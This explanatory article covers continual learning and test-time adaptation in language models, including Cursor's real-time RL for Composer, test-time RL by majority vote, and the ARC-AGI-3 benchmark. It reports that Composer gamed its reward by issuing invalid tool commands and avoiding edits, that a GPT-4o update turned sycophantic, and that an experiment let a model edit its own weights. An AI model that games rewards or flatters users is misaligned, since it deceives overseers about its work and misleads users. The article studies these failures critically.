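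*Self-distillation* uses the model as its own teacher. In one version, the teacher is a copy of the model with a worked example in its prompt, and the student is a copy that answers without the example. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to do unaided what it could previously do only with help from its context. The student generates the answers used in training, so they stay close to what the model would already produce. Hou and colleagues report that training on a model's own outputs (on-policy training) tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from elsewhere, because the model's behaviour changes less. The method is limited by how well the model learns in context, and the teacher's errors are trained into the weights too.

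### Updating models that are at work

Most research on forgetting uses artificial sequences of tasks, but *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on real data from Bosch. The models predict maintenance needs from sensor data. Over five years the data grew to cover 25 product configurations, and the models had to learn new configurations while still working for the old ones, which remained in production. The machines generate too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch each time.

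The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, a way of choosing actions that hold up when predictions are wrong. The combined method cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. That it did better than separate models suggests that learning from some configurations improved predictions for others, although the optimisation step may account for part of the savings. The study used historical Bosch data and didn't measure savings in a factory running the system. Prediction from sensor data is also a narrow task, and a machine's later condition can provide a fairly clear signal for training.

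*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding language model, Composer, on much less tidy signals from live use. Developers normally train such models in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so training differs from real use. Cursor addresses this mismatch by repeatedly training Composer on real users' responses.

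1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer and records how users respond to it.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, and Cursor releases it if it shows no significant decline.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the training on-policy, meaning that the data come from nearly the same version of the model that is being trained on them. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, and the gains in quality are modest.

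The model also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if the team had not noticed and changed the reward.

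In another reply to Patel's post, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* predicted something similar to this real-time training. Developers would reach continual learning gradually, by adding a training run on fresh data every week and eventually every day. But such training doesn't yet give Patel the assistant he wanted, because Composer learns what pleases users on average, and a preference that only one user has will hardly affect the shared weights. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

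### Models that write their own training data

Patel could imagine a model that turns a user's general comments into practice problems and trains on them, but he thought this would be very hard to build. Researchers have since automated parts of the process. In SEAL, a method from June 2025, a model writes its own training data and trains on it.

Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses a second language model to teach a model about events after its cutoff, Inc. Russia reports. The second model writes artificial news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the first model trains on them. To make sure that no model had already learned the answers, the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup that Brazil wins. Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly after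 this training, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternative methods. The corresponding scores for Gemma 3 were 79.07% and 53.73%.

The advantage was largest on questions that required the model to connect several events. Ordinary search still worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. Rewriting the material in many forms seems to help a model reason with it, but a number is useful only if the model recalls it exactly. The tests used a closed fictional world, so they don't show how the method would perform on real news that is incomplete or wrong.

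In a newer approach, a model edits weights directly instead of being trained. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. They gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, some graded mathematics answers and a programming workspace. It could test a proposed edit up to 20 times. In eight sessions of the main protocol, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

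The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment didn't test whether improvements can accumulate, which is the hard part of continual learning. The Rio Times had found no independent replication, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

### Why most models stay frozen

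Technical difficulty is only one reason why developers usually keep a large model's weights fixed from one version to the next.

Testing also limits how often developers can update a model's weights. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends that developers update weights infrequently and run regression tests before and after each update to check that the model can still do what it did before. If a full set of tests takes a week, updating every five hours would produce more than 30 new versions before the results arrived. Cursor manages with automated tests on one kind of work, but a general assistant's developers have far more behaviour to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, adds that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

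Giving each user personal weights would also be expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so full copies for a million users would take up a million terabytes. Running separate copies would also require more computing per answer, because a processor is efficient only when it answers many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences of text to make full use of the hardware, and that a person running a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing per answer. A large company could generate enough traffic for its own copy. For everyone else, adapters reduce the problem by letting many users share one main model, but only if a small adapter can hold what the system has to learn.

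Privacy is a stronger objection to updating shared weights than personal ones. *RADE* cites research showing that memorised training text can be recovered from language models. If a provider trained one model on the work of all its customers, one company's contract might appear in an answer to another. If the model learned from all feedback, hostile users could also teach it whatever they liked.

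Mistakes are also hard to remove from weights. An operator can delete a wrong note from a memory file and leave the rest alone. With weights, the operator can restore an earlier version, but this also discards anything useful the model has learned since. When the developer replaces the main model, an adapter trained for the old one generally won't work with the new one, so the operator has to train another from whatever data remain.

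In the experiments in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, updating a model's weights with new facts lowered its accuracy on unrelated facts by three to four percentage points. The paper recommends retrieval for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed. It recommends weight updates for stable facts that the system uses constantly, or for settings without retrieval. Weight updates may also be the right way to teach a system to use the other routes well. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026), which compared updates to the context with updates to the weights, suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve how agents use the experience they have kept.

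## How does a system know it is adapting in the right direction?

However a system adapts, it needs some signal of which answers are better. Some tasks come with that signal, such as puzzles with worked examples or coding jobs with tests that an agent can run after each attempt. Mathematics and software are unusual because a program can often check an answer at once. In most ordinary use, the right answer is missing, arrives late, or is disputed. Researchers have looked for substitutes in the inputs and in the model's own outputs, and companies have looked for them in users' reactions.

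### A side task with a free answer

A program that turns a photograph on its side can record how far it turned it, so the angle is a label that costs nothing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used this to adapt image classifiers. Their network has a set of shared layers that feed two branches. One branch names the object in the picture, and the other predicts whether the picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The team trained both branches on labelled photographs. When a new image arrives in use, the procedure is:

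1. Make a batch of copies of the image, randomly cropped, flipped and rotated.
2. Predict each copy's rotation, and take ten small steps of gradient descent on the shared layers to reduce the errors.
3. Name the object, using the updated shared layers and the unchanged object branch.
4. Discard the update. (An online version keeps it for the next image and takes only one step per image.)

Suppose **g**_side and **g**_main are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights. A small step of size *η* on the side task changes the main loss by about

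−*η* (**g**_main · **g**_side).

The step therefore helps only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove a condition of this sort for a simple class of models. The system can't check this condition in use, because calculating **g**_main requires the true label.

In their experiments the condition seems to have held quite often. On small images with heavy artificial damage, such as noise or blur, the online version was often more than ten points better than an identically trained network with fixed weights, and never more than 0.2 points worse. On video frames, it raised accuracy from 15.5% to 22.4% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, but made no difference for cars or aeroplanes. The team attributes this to rotation being more meaningful for dogs and ships. A ship is nearly always upright, whereas an aeroplane can appear at many angles.

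A drop in a network's accuracy on a side task can be a sign that conditions no longer match its training, but training on some side tasks can do harm. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) found that a network's accuracy at predicting rotation tracks its accuracy at naming objects as conditions change. Accuracy on a jigsaw task tracked it too, but training on the jigsaw made the network worse at naming objects.

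Predicting rotation has helped much less with models that answer questions about images. In *Learning from Another Angle*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to predict the rotation of each test image before the model answered. Most gains were under one point, and the largest was from 42.6 to 44.6 on MMVet, a test of multi-step reasoning about images. The angle is always a correct label, but recognizing a picture's orientation probably does little to help a model answer a question that depends on knowledge or reasoning.

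### Making the model more certain

Sun and colleagues' method works only if the network learned the side task during its original training. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, wanted a method that would leave the original training alone, and used the model's own uncertainty as the signal. They measured it by entropy,

*H* = − Σ *p*_c log *p*_c, summed over all classes *c*,

where *p*_c is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. If a model divides its probability 50/30/20 between three classes, the entropy is 1.03. At 90/5/5 it is 0.39, and when one class has all the probability it is zero. For each batch of test images, Tent adjusts the weights to lower the average entropy. It changes only the scales and shifts that the network applies between layers, which are under 1% of the weights.

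Tent uses confidence as a guide because confident predictions are right more often, which its developers confirmed on damaged images. On ImageNet-C, a large collection of such images, Tent cut the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler method that only re-estimates the averages the network uses to standardise its activations.

But the entropy formula contains no term for the true answer. Entropy is zero whenever the model is certain, even if it is wrong or puts every image into the same class. Optimising a whole batch with shared weights makes these degenerate solutions harder to reach but doesn't exclude them.

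Whether certainty is a good guide depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. A classifier trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent reduced this to 8.2% after ten passes through the data. A classifier trained on handwritten digits initially misread 71.3% of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

Errors can accumulate over long streams of inputs because each update starts from the weights that the last one left. If an early batch pushes the model towards a wrong class, later predictions will favour that class and the next update will reinforce it. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, identifies this risk and cites a finding that adapting on very uncertain samples can reduce accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two methods for reducing these errors.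 EATA updates only on predictions whose entropy is below a threshold, and SAR adjusts the model towards weights where a small further change would hardly alter the entropy. Both make the signal less noisy, but confident errors still pass EATA's filter.

The rotation signal doesn't decay in this way, because the recorded angle stays correct however far the model has drifted. Sun and colleagues ran their online version over 50,000 damaged images, and its accuracy was still rising at the end. The online version also did better than fixed weights when the noise increased gradually. Each stream had only one type of damage, so these tests don't show what happens when conditions change abruptly.

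Language-model agents can get into a similar loop when they train on their own text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, updated an adapter every five steps while an agent worked through simulated household tasks, training it to predict the text of the agent's latest step. That text contained new information while the agent was making progress, but a stuck agent repeated itself, and training on the repetition made it more likely to do so again. In failed attempts, repeated text rose early and stayed high, so the team reduced the training weight of phrases that earlier updates had covered.

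| Model | No training | Trained on its own text | Repeated phrases weighted down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7% | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed. The gains are small, and the team concludes that the method mostly preserves skills the model already has. The system resets the adapter after each task, so errors can't build up across tasks.

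### Letting the model vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer. The method suits questions with a definite answer. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and those that match the most common one get a reward of 1, while the others get 0.

Suppose the right answer to a question gets 40% of the samples and no wrong answer gets more than 5%. The right answer wins the vote, and training makes it more likely. But if a common mistake, such as forgetting to convert the units, gets 45%, the mistake wins the vote instead. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, the shares change as follows.

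| Rounds of training | Right answer, errors scattered | Right answer, one common error | The common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 19% | 73% |
| 5 | 84% | 10% | 86% |

In both cases, the model starts out equally good at the question. The outcome depends on how its errors are distributed, which can't be determined without knowing which answer is right.

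Results on mathematics problems mostly look like the first case. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 score came close to the score from training with the correct answers. The model was tested on the same questions it had practised on, but its scores on other benchmarks also rose, so it had learned more than those particular questions.

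The method works well even when the vote is usually wrong. Early in training on AIME, the vote chose the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This happened because wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong answer the vote chose, and so correctly received no reward.

I would partly discount that 92%. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, giving the right answer 8 times, one wrong answer 15 times, and assorted other wrong answers 77 times. The vote picks the wrong answer that appeared 15 times, so every positive reward goes to it. Yet 77% of the rewards are correct, because the 77 other wrong answers get no positive reward. Training on this question can't teach the right answer, so the improvement probably comes from questions where the vote was right.

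*TRUER* (2026) checked the rewards in a run on MATH-500 and found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the reward errors in the final part of training.

### When the vote is wrong

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, call the dangerous case concentrated error, in which a model's wrong answers tend to agree. It is more likely when there are few possible answers. A competition problem can have hundreds of wrong answers, but a question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, has only three. Five of the six models that Zuo and colleagues trained on GPQA gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points, far less than on mathematics, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. Mehrish and Vascon found that the same model fell from 23.5% to 21.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had little knowledge for the vote to amplify.

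Average scores can also hide falling accuracy on individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem through training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were solvable at first but were answered less accurately after training, while only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solvable. Results on MATH-500 varied greatly between models.

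| Model | Score before | Score after | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama's score rose even though its accuracy fell on more than half of the problems, because it went from solving other problems some of the time to solving them nearly every time. Zuo and colleagues reported a higher final score of 61.6% for the same model, so the outcome also depends on the training settings.

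On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer had won about 58% of the votes early in training, but by the last third it almost never won. Once a wrong answer had taken the lead, the right one rarely regained it. The simple calculation above can't produce this reversal because it treats each question separately. In a real network, all the questions share the same weights, and Lin and colleagues suspect that training on hard problems makes the model worse at easier ones.

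Taking more samples doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The sample may fail to reflect the answer the model favours, or the model may favour a wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, if the model gives the right one with probability *ρ*, the chance that a vote of *m* samples misses the favoured answer is at most

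exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²).

If *ρ* is 0.6, the vote is wrong at most 27% of the time with 65 samples and at most 0.6% with 257. If *ρ* is 0.4, by the same formula, the vote is wrong at least 73% of the time with 65 samples and at least 99.4% with 257. A larger vote makes the system more likely to settle on the answer it already tends to give, and the size of the majority doesn't show whether that answer is right.

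Some methods try to get more information from the same samples. Mehrish and Vascon compare the reasoning behind the sampled answers and give more weight to samples the model generated with more confidence. If 8 samples give the right answer and 24 give the same wrong one, similarity alone favors the right answer only if the reasoning behind it is about 3.3 times as coherent. That threshold falls when the model is more confident in the right answer and rises when it is more confident in the wrong one. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, their method gained 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for plain voting.

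Other methods use the majority vote more cautiously. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer changes, and skip many updates on questions where it used to change but has since become stable. Their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 15.6% to 24.1%, but added only one point on MATH-500.

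When a system's answers confidently agree on the same mistake, only outside information can expose it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often as problems get harder. To correct for this, it gives more weight to answers that a tool has verified, which helps only on tasks where answers can be checked.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't avoid the dependency either. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a frozen model answer several rewordings of a question, compare the majority answer with a confident minority one, and write rules for later use. One rule is to count Henry himself as well as his three friends when dividing the pizza. If every answer is different, the system writes no rule. For open-ended tasks, which have no majority answer,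 it favours the responses most similar to the model's own default response. This measures how consistent the responses are, and consistent responses can still be wrong.

### When users supply the signal

Users can tell a system things it can't work out from its own outputs. But their ratings measure whether they liked an answer, which isn't always the same as whether it was good for them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

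OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the rest, so the episode doesn't show that ratings alone caused the sycophancy. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

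The checks before release failed for a related reason. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like it, but the comparison relied partly on the same kind of signal that had gone into training, so it was likely to favour whatever the training had produced. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the user data were positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would block future releases over behavioural problems even when the numbers look good.

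Cursor's Composer had a similar problem when it learned to avoid risky edits. In both cases the signal was informative until training began to optimize for it. A developer can guard against this by keeping at least one measure out of training and using it only to check the system.

### When the answer comes late or never

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it takes longer to measure. If a user is unhappy with an assistant after six months, it is hard to know which of several hundred conversations was responsible, and the company may have replaced the model in the meantime.

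Delayed feedback also lets mistakes accumulate. Suppose the shipping company's assistant assigns customs codes to 1,000 parcels a day, and the customs authority audits them six months later. An assistant that adapts in the wrong direction on the first day will have miscoded up to 180,000 parcels before the first audit result arrives. If the rules have changed by then, the result will reflect the old ones.

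An early signal can stand in for a late one if someone has checked that the two are correlated. For example, when Ward-Fear's team hung up toad carcasses for crocodiles, nausea stood in for death. The shipping company could likewise treat parcels that customs officers return within a week as an early sign of miscoding. When the audits arrive, it can check whether the returned parcels were the miscoded ones, and stop using the signal if they weren't.

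Expert review of a small random sample costs more per case but doesn't depend on such a link. If a customs specialist checks 50 of the 1,000 parcels each day, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10% would increase the errors found from about one a day to about five, which is enough to notice within days. The sample has to be random because an assistant that chooses which cases to refer will leave out the mistakes it made with high confidence.

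A system can also check the parts of a task that have definite answers. In a legal brief, for example, a program can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the quotations match their sources, but it can't determine whether the brief will persuade a judge a year later. Adapting to these checks should reduce invented citations, though it could also produce briefs that are accurate but unpersuasive.

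Some questions never get an answer, such as whether advice to leave a job was right, since nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Developers can ask reviewers to judge such advice against a written standard, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. This shows only whether the advice followed the standard, which people may still dispute. Matters of personal taste are easier to judge. When Patel rewrote a model's paragraphs, his edits were correct by definition, because the aim was to write in a way he liked. A system can safely learn such preferences from one person's corrections if it applies them only to that person's work.

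## Can current systems master environments whose rules they have never seen?

Games avoid most of these problems with feedback because the program that runs a game responds immediately to every move and records exactly when a player wins. Researchers can therefore use new games to test whether a system learns unfamiliar rules. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this, ARC-AGI-3 with visual puzzle games and Learn2Play Bench with text games.

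### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games that a small studio built by hand. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, though a game may accept only some of these actions. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

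In one game, for example, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The studio left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". It also compared games by the length of the programs that could solve them. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

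The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. The other 110 are private, harder, and mostly use different rules. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of these, called the semi-private set, and keeps the rest for its prize contest.

To see how well people do at the games, the studio invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game without instructions, and the studio kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people. Most people would not solve them all.

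The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level it is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the system used and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who finished that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Testers stop a run after five times the baseline, when the level could earn at most 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck scores one fifteenth, or 6.7%.

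This scale is hard for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the early models did wrong

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1% on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, still below Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of these two models and found three common mistakes. Coding agents did the first pass, and people checked the findings by hand.

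The most common mistake was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

Both models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others from their training data, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. As with the library function whose inputs were reversed, relying on a familiar answer led to mistakes.

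Winning a level also reinforced the models' wrong explanations of a game's rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on targets.

The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others and never turned it into a plan. This comparison is rougher than the scores, because ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get it to describe its thinking.

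Researchers disagree about whether the models could perceive the games correctly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3, where models receive each screen as a grid of numbers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes the opposite view. It cites a variant of one game on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, with the screens in the same format both times. But the Duke harness also let the model run code on its record of the game, and that code may have helped it interpret the screens.

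### How GPT-6 Astra adapted

Scores then rose quickly. On the standard harness and the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026. On a second harness, which carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9%.

Astra's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it learned each game only through its context. In the standard harness, a model's written reply carries over to the next turn, and Astra used this to keep notes. ARC Prize reports that these notes were more precise and compact than those of earlier models. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for two steps in a plan to move coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control, the player's position and the lengths of moving parts.

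Notes like these amount to a small model of the game. They list the objects, the rules that connect them and the current state, so the system can predict the result of a move before making it. Opus 4.7 had the first two facts about the bucket but no model of the game that included them.

On the harness that keeps its reasoning, Astra also used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that frontier models usually either fail to understand how a game works or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected exploration to remain a weakness of AI systems even after they could solve the games.

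The baseline counts only people who finished the level, so beating it is harder than beating an average player. But counting actions favours a machine in one respect, because a model can compute for as long as it likes between moves without losing points, while a person often finds it quicker to press a key and see what happens than to think first. The testers' $5 bonus for solving a game also didn't depend on how many moves they took. People cost far less than the model. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while the testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

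### Was the model losing its memory?

In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark although it could finish commercial video games, OpenAI had already suspected that the standard harness was part of the problem. Before each move, the model writes reasoning that users don't see. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and the model's brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game.

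OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the model's private reasoning, and it turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model on the easier games, and it didn't report how much each setting contributed.

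ARC Prize's tests of Astra are better evidence, because ARC Prize is an outside organisation and ran them on private games. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the same two features. It ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
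| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting. When it wasn't, Astra did better the more it reasoned, except that it did better with no reasoning than with a little (top of the table). That exception may be because a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation.

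For Astra, the answer is largely yes. The Provider Adapter gave it no rules, hints or tools, so Astra could already learn the games, but the standard harness kept removing part of what it had learned. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

Memory doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features scored 38.3% on the easier public games, far below Astra's score on the harder ones. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol when both used the standard harness. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, so the comparison wrongly attributes the gain from better memory to the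 new model.

Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is for. The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike. ARC Prize also argues that a generally intelligent system should manage with the standard harness, since it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Deciding what to write down is part of learning, and Astra still loses more than a third of the available score with the standard harness.

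### Harnesses that do more

Other harnesses supply tools as well as memory. *PRO-LONG* (2026) logs every move and screen in a file, which the model searches with code. This is the retrieval route, except that the store holds the model's own experience. In one run the model wrote a program that replayed every logged move to check whether the model's theory of the game predicted the resulting screens. *Schema* (2026) builds its method on this idea. The model writes the rules as a program, tests the program against its history and then uses it to plan.

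This check would have caught Opus 4.7's belief about teleporting if any recorded move contradicted it. It can't catch an error about something the player hasn't yet touched. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes the same limit for objects the system has never visited.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with the screen. The human testers could not write programs, so ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

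Some vendors claim near-perfect scores with their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official test. It also reports that Nvidia reached 100% with the same model. These results are unverified. Strands Agents used 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while the official score comes from private games. ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. It released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little public scores can mean.

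A harness built around known games may also fail on others. The Duke harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game left it at 0.0% on another. When researchers built harnesses using three public games, the gains did not reliably carry over to the other public games.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, looked for improvements that don't depend on the game. He ran the same coding agent in several kinds of environment and changed one instruction, which encouraged it to stop and report when it had difficulty. A simple script then sent it a reminder of its goal and an instruction to continue. This raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and settings.

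An agent with procedures written for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent, so Rodionov moved one of those procedures into the general agent. A script restarted the level after a lost game instead of leaving the restart to the model. The model's instructions already covered restarting, but the change closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap. Having the right information in context did not ensure that the model used it. The better versions also used more computing, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better procedures from the effect of extra reasoning.

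### Learning over repeated attempts

ARC-AGI-3 has only one kind of environment, and a system must read a visual layout to play. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 new games that use only text. The player knows the goal and sees a list of possible actions, but has to discover the rules. Some rules contradict common sense. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. The player gets five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest, and can use what it learned in earlier attempts.

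The team tested 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, with three separate runs of each game. It also paid college students to play, 21 to 30 per game, with bonuses for the highest scores. The students couldn't use code or AI tools. A score of 100 is the best possible result in 14 of the games and an estimate or partial reference in the others.

| Player | Peak score | Mean score | Learning gain |
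|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best three students | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| Best five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The peak is the best score in a run, and the mean is the average score over all attempts. The learning gain is the average score of the last few attempts minus that of the first few, usually two of each in the short games and three in the long ones.

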